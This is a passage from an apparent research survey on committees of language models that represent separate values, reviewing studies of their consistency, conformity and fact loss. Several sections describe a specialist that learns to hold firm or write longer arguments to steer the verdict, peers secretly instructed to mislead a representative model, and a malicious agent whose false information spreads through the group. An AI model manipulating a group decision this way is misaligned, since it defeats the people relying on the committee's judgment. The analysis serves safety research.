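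## What experiments with committees of language models have found

The theorems about committees take each member's judgments as given and assume they are consistent. In practice, the specialists would be language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a request or with what another model has just written. Researchers have run many experiments on groups of models, but few give each value its own member. Most measure the quality of the final answer and provide little evidence about whether the committee is consistent, hard to manipulate or able to act.

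### Committees with one member per value

Wu and colleagues built their five moral agents from an open model with 12 billion parameters and tested them on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a public collection of about 114,000 prompts and responses, with answers that people had revised. They graded the outputs with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the wording matches the human-revised answer, from 0 to 1.

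| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Best single agent (Loyalty) | 0.138 |
| Five full answers merged directly | 0.132 |
| Best earlier method for combining values | 0.145 |
| Moral claims combined by average score | 0.159 |
| Moral claims combined by average rank | 0.169 |

Merging the five answers directly did slightly worse than using the Loyalty agent alone. Splitting the answers into single claims and combining those did better, but the test favoured this method in two ways. The method chose its grouping using the same human answer it was graded against, which the single agents didn't have. The human answers are also short, usually with one or two moral ideas, so a system that outputs one claim will tend to match them better than an agent that writes a longer reply.

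These results don't show whether the system is consistent or whether its agents would manipulate the outcome. The system always produces an answer, so it can act, but nobody asked it linked questions that it could have answered inconsistently. The agents were also trained separately, with no reward for the final result, so training gave them no incentive to manipulate it.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the part of their Automated Parliament that scores answers. They showed three chatbots 40 answers to moral questions, each with human scores under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and asked them to score 20 more. For comparison, the same chatbots gave each answer one score for all three theories, without seeing any examples. The loss below is the sum of the squared differences from the human scores, so lower is better.

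| | One score, no examples | Three scores, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 |

The loss fell by between 35% and 72%, but the comparison changes two things at once, so the examples may have caused the drop rather than the separate scores. The test is also easy to do well on. The human scores average 0.8, and a program that answered 0.8 to every question under every theory would have had a loss of about 3.7, slightly better than ChatGPT with three scores. The trial involved no bargaining or voting, so it did not test any of the three demands.

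### Whether a single member is consistent

Even a dictatorship, which meets all three demands in theory, fails if the dictator contradicts itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions within single models. They wrote four moral scenarios and put each to a model in three wordings for each of three schools of ethics, 36 prompts in all. In one scenario, someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. One deontological wording includes the objection that the lie breaks a universal duty to tell the truth, while another includes the objection that telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

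Three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered every prompt. AI agents and human annotators translated the replies into formal logic, and the researchers compared the three replies to each scenario in pairs. The individual results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%, across all scenarios and schools of ethics. The headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology alone, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

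Some of these conflicts are debatable. In one example, one reply says the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and another says it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning, but a person could easily hold both views. The true rate of flat contradiction may therefore be lower. Current models may also do better than these small ones.

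*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a design that avoids translating text into logic. Each scenario puts an AI agent under time pressure and ends in one measurable action, such as entering or withholding an intervention code during a chemical spill. Either choice is morally defensible, so the assessor penalises the agent only for choosing inconsistently.

The theorems assume that a member's answers to p, q and r are consistent with one another at one time, which is slightly different from being stable across wordings. A specialist could meet that condition under every wording and still accept the entitlement under one and reject it under another. The committee would then have a different profile for each wording, and even a consistent voting rule would give different verdicts on the same request.

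The theorems assume that each member is consistent, which could also often be false. Suppose each of three specialists, asked the questions separately, gives a verdict that doesn't fit its own reasons 10% of the time. If these lapses are independent, at least one specialist is inconsistent on 27% of requests. The designer can prevent this by asking only for the reasons, p and q, and having software work out each member's verdict, r, but software can't stop the answers to p and q from changing with the wording of the questions.

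A specialist also has to keep representing its value when facts count against its position. *When Roles Fail* (2026) tested models as charitable or critical advocates in the analysis of political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make the charitable role collapse, while the critical role held up much better against supporting facts. If this carries over to value specialists, the Helpfulness specialist might stop arguing for a request after one unfavourable detail, while the Harm-avoidance specialist kept objecting. The committee would then refuse more often than its voting rule suggests.

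### Moral judgments that shift in a group

Discussion can shift a group's judgments even when all its members start with the same values. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and privately rated the action again.

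The models rated it more acceptable in groups than alone to harm one person directly for the benefit of several, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five others. In these personal dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. The increase for personal dilemmas appeared in all six models, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

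Human groups shift in the same direction, and earlier research attributes this to greater attention to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 became more favourable to breaking a moral rule when the benefits were large, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes.

Since the members of each group were identical, the shift can't have come from combining conflicting values. Testing each specialist alone would miss such a shift. A Harm-avoidance specialist, for example, might use its veto less often after a discussion than its solo answers suggest. The experiment doesn't test any of the three demands, but it matters for alignment because a committee could meet all three and still come to accept harms that none of its members would accept alone.

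### Who gives way, and who speaks first

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied models that start out disagreeing. They collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in an everyday conflict, and kept the 1,000 that had divided the forum most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then worked in pairs to assign blame, choosing among five verdicts. In the first format, both models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, they saw each other's reasoning and tried again, for up to four rounds.

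| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

On 290 of the 1,000 dilemmas, GPT and Gemini disagreed at first and later agreed. GPT changed its verdict on only six of the 1,000, so the pair settled on GPT's original answer in at least 284 of those 290 cases, even though nothing in the procedure gave GPT more power.

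If the member that holds firm usually gets the verdict it favors, training that rewards a specialist based on the final verdict will teach it never to change its position. The specialist could then manipulate the committee without misreporting anything.

The pattern changed when the models took turns and could see the verdicts already given in that round. GPT agreed straight away nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed straight away only about 40% of the time when GPT spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each matching verdict earlier in the round multiplied the odds of GPT choosing that verdict by 8.7 and of Gemini choosing it by 5.2, but hardly changed Claude's odds.

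The outcome here depends on the order of the speakers, as it did earlier on the order of the questions, and a designer could just as easily set this order without thinking. When all three models took turns, with GPT first and Claude last, GPT steered over 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the author of blame. The effect disappeared when Claude went second.

Collecting every answer before showing any of them removes the advantage of speaking first, but any discussion afterwards still favours the model that changes its answer least readily. Asking the models to give consensus more weight helped only partly. GPT and Gemini then reached agreement on 92.7% of dilemmas instead of 82.6%, but in some cases two models swapped verdicts because each adopted the other's at the same time.

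Between 9% and 17% of dilemmas still had no verdict after four rounds, so a committee that relied on discussion would need a default for when its members can't agree. However, the dilemmas were deliberately divisive, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, with models that newer ones have since replaced.

Models may also agree too easily. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), models discussing contested questions are polite and give reasons, but rarely defend incompatible positions. When they seem to disagree, they are usually describing different aspects of a view they share. A designer who adds specialists to get real objections should check that the objections conflict with the proposal and don't just add detail to it.

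A coordinator model that decides cases the committee can't resolve would bring its own leanings to them. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compares how models treat questions without a consensus when acting as answerers, debaters and judges. The models gave balanced replies as answerers but took definite sides as judges, for example by defaulting to "no" where the scientific evidence was mixed.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

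A committee's members may also agree because the reasons for their disagreement have dropped out of the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 710 ethical conflicts and 1,044 public issues from the news. The researchers broke the background of each issue into short factual statements and marked those that could change how someone judged the issue. They gave each model some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then tracked which facts still appeared in the models' answers over three rounds.

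By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any member's answer. Some loss is normal when people summarise, but discussion made it much worse. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds when members did not interact and 68% when all members could read each other's answers. The models' positions also converged over the same rounds.

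These figures rely on imperfect labels. Models marked the critical facts and judged which ones survived, and human annotators agreed with the labels of critical facts about 77% of the time. Still, the losses are large, and they led to wrong judgments. In a separate test on uncontroversial moral cases, the group reached the wrong judgment 19% of the time, although a single model with all the facts had judged the same cases correctly.

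The groups also drifted towards the answer the underlying model would have given by itself. The majority's final position matched that answer in roughly 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and which members could read each other's messages. The members had started from different facts and positions, so a committee of specialists built on one model may also drift towards that model's usual answer as its members talk.

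Wan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to be stubborn preserved their differences of opinion but barely helped the group retain facts. Mixing models from three companies worked better. That group kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of different GPT models. Neither remedy would work nearly as well as keeping a written list of facts outside the conversation, which Wan and colleagues suggest for future systems and which a designer could add to almost any committee.

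In the experiment with a malicious member, one GPT-4.1 agent received false information about a news story and a position opposed to the others', while the rest received true but partial evidence. The false information appeared in 59% of the group's final outputs, and only 13% of the groups that picked it up early had dropped it by the end. Only 19% of critical facts survived, compared with 32% without the malicious member. GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it could read the whole article. This suggests that a committee might be harder to manipulate if every specialist received the full request instead of only the facts that suit its role.

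### Questions with a right answer

Groups of models have a better record on factual questions, where a model that changes its answer can switch to a correct one. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' accuracy changed after they exchanged answers. On a test of general knowledge, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer and gained one percentage point.

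On a moral question, the same pattern would show only that one model had adopted the other's opinion. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found a similar imbalance between Gemini and GPT, but their data don't show that GPT was right. Results showing that discussion improves accuracy therefore support using it to settle p (whether company policy allows the lookup) more than to make the value judgment in q.

Even on factual questions, the result can depend on when the models vote. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three models answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority answer changes from 17, which is wrong, to 13, which is correct. Ruan and colleagues propose waiting until agreement has lasted long enough to count as stable, which makes a temporary majority less likely to determine the answer.

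*Debate or Vote* (2025) supports voting without discussion. It gives a result like Condorcet's theorem for questions with several possible answers, which requires only that the correct answer be slightly more likely than any particular wrong one. This result also fails if the models share their mistakes. To address this, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes merging duplicate lines of reasoning and examining the points where the remaining ones diverge, so that five copies of one argument count as one.

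Whether voting or consensus works better seems to depend on the size of the models. In tests of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) finds that models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they had to agree on an answer, because they could find and correct each other's errors. Models with around 8 billion parameters did better by voting, since they tended to adopt the first or most common argument even if it was wrong. Capable specialists might therefore benefit from discussing what the policy says, though this is no evidence that they should also negotiate how much risk is acceptable.

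### A representative under pressure

Many designs end with one model that reads the members' opinions and writes the group's answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the other members can mislead this model. It read five peers' answers and reasons before giving its own answer. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions all had a correct answer and covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. Six models took part, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B.

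Most representatives coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. Gemma's accuracy was below 10% when all five peers argued for the wrong answer. A reasoning model serving as the representative was similarly vulnerable.

A simple majority vote would also fail with three misleading peers out of five, but the representative has weaknesses that a vote lacks. With only one misleading peer, its accuracy fell as that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. More capable peers were also more misleading, and in some settings so were peers that stressed their expertise or presented their case as formal logic. A specialist could sway the verdict by learning to write longer arguments.

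These results strengthen the case for using a model only to break ties, preferably giving it short statements of equal length from each member. They concern factual questions, where the researchers could tell when the representative was wrong. On a question about values, the same pressure might sway the representative just as much without producing an error that researchers could measure.

### Measuring the contradiction itself

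No published study seems to have measured how often majority voting leads a committee of language models to accept the reasons for an action but reject the action itself. As recently as 2026, Dietrich and List used invented experts to illustrate the problem. An experiment to measure this would be fairly simple to run.

An experiment could give 1,500 requests for personal information, like the one about the borrowed tools, to three specialists, one each for helpfulness, harm-avoidance and lawfulness. Each specialist would answer three questions (whether the requester is entitled to the information, whether the risk is acceptable, and whether to comply) in separate runs, so that one answer can't influence the next. Because a model's output varies, it would answer each question five times and the most common answer would count, for a total of 67,500 short runs. A second committee of three identical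 generalists would do the same, to show how much of the result is due to dividing the members by value.

The main measure is the share of contradictions among requests where majorities accept both conditions. If all 64 profiles were equally likely, about 375 of the 1,500 requests would fall into this group, and 37.5% of those would be contradictions. A group of 375 is large enough to estimate a rate of that size to within five percentage points. Specialists that object mainly on their own grounds should produce a higher rate. Identical generalists should produce a lower one because they tend to make the same objections.

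The researchers would have to separate two causes of contradictory majorities: inconsistency within individual specialists, and the combining of answers from consistent ones. Suppose all three specialists accept both conditions for complying, but two of them say no when asked separately whether to comply. The majorities then contradict each other because those two specialists are inconsistent, even though all three agree on the conditions. To rule out this cause, the researchers can replace each specialist's reported verdict with the one implied by its own answers to p and q. Any contradictions that remain come from combining consistent specialists' answers, which is the problem the theorems describe.

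Two variations would add a good deal. In the first, the specialists discuss each request and then answer again. If the contradictions become rarer, counting the facts in their answers, as Wan and colleagues did, would help show whether the specialists learned from each other or just forgot their objections. The second drops the designer's fixed rule. As in Dietrich and List's example, the members judge a claim, whether a second claim follows from it, and the second claim itself, so they can also disagree about whether the second claim follows.

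The researchers can count contradictions without an answer key, which the accuracy tests required. They don't have to decide whether the colleague's address should stay private, so they can use the disputed requests that a committee of values is supposed to help with.
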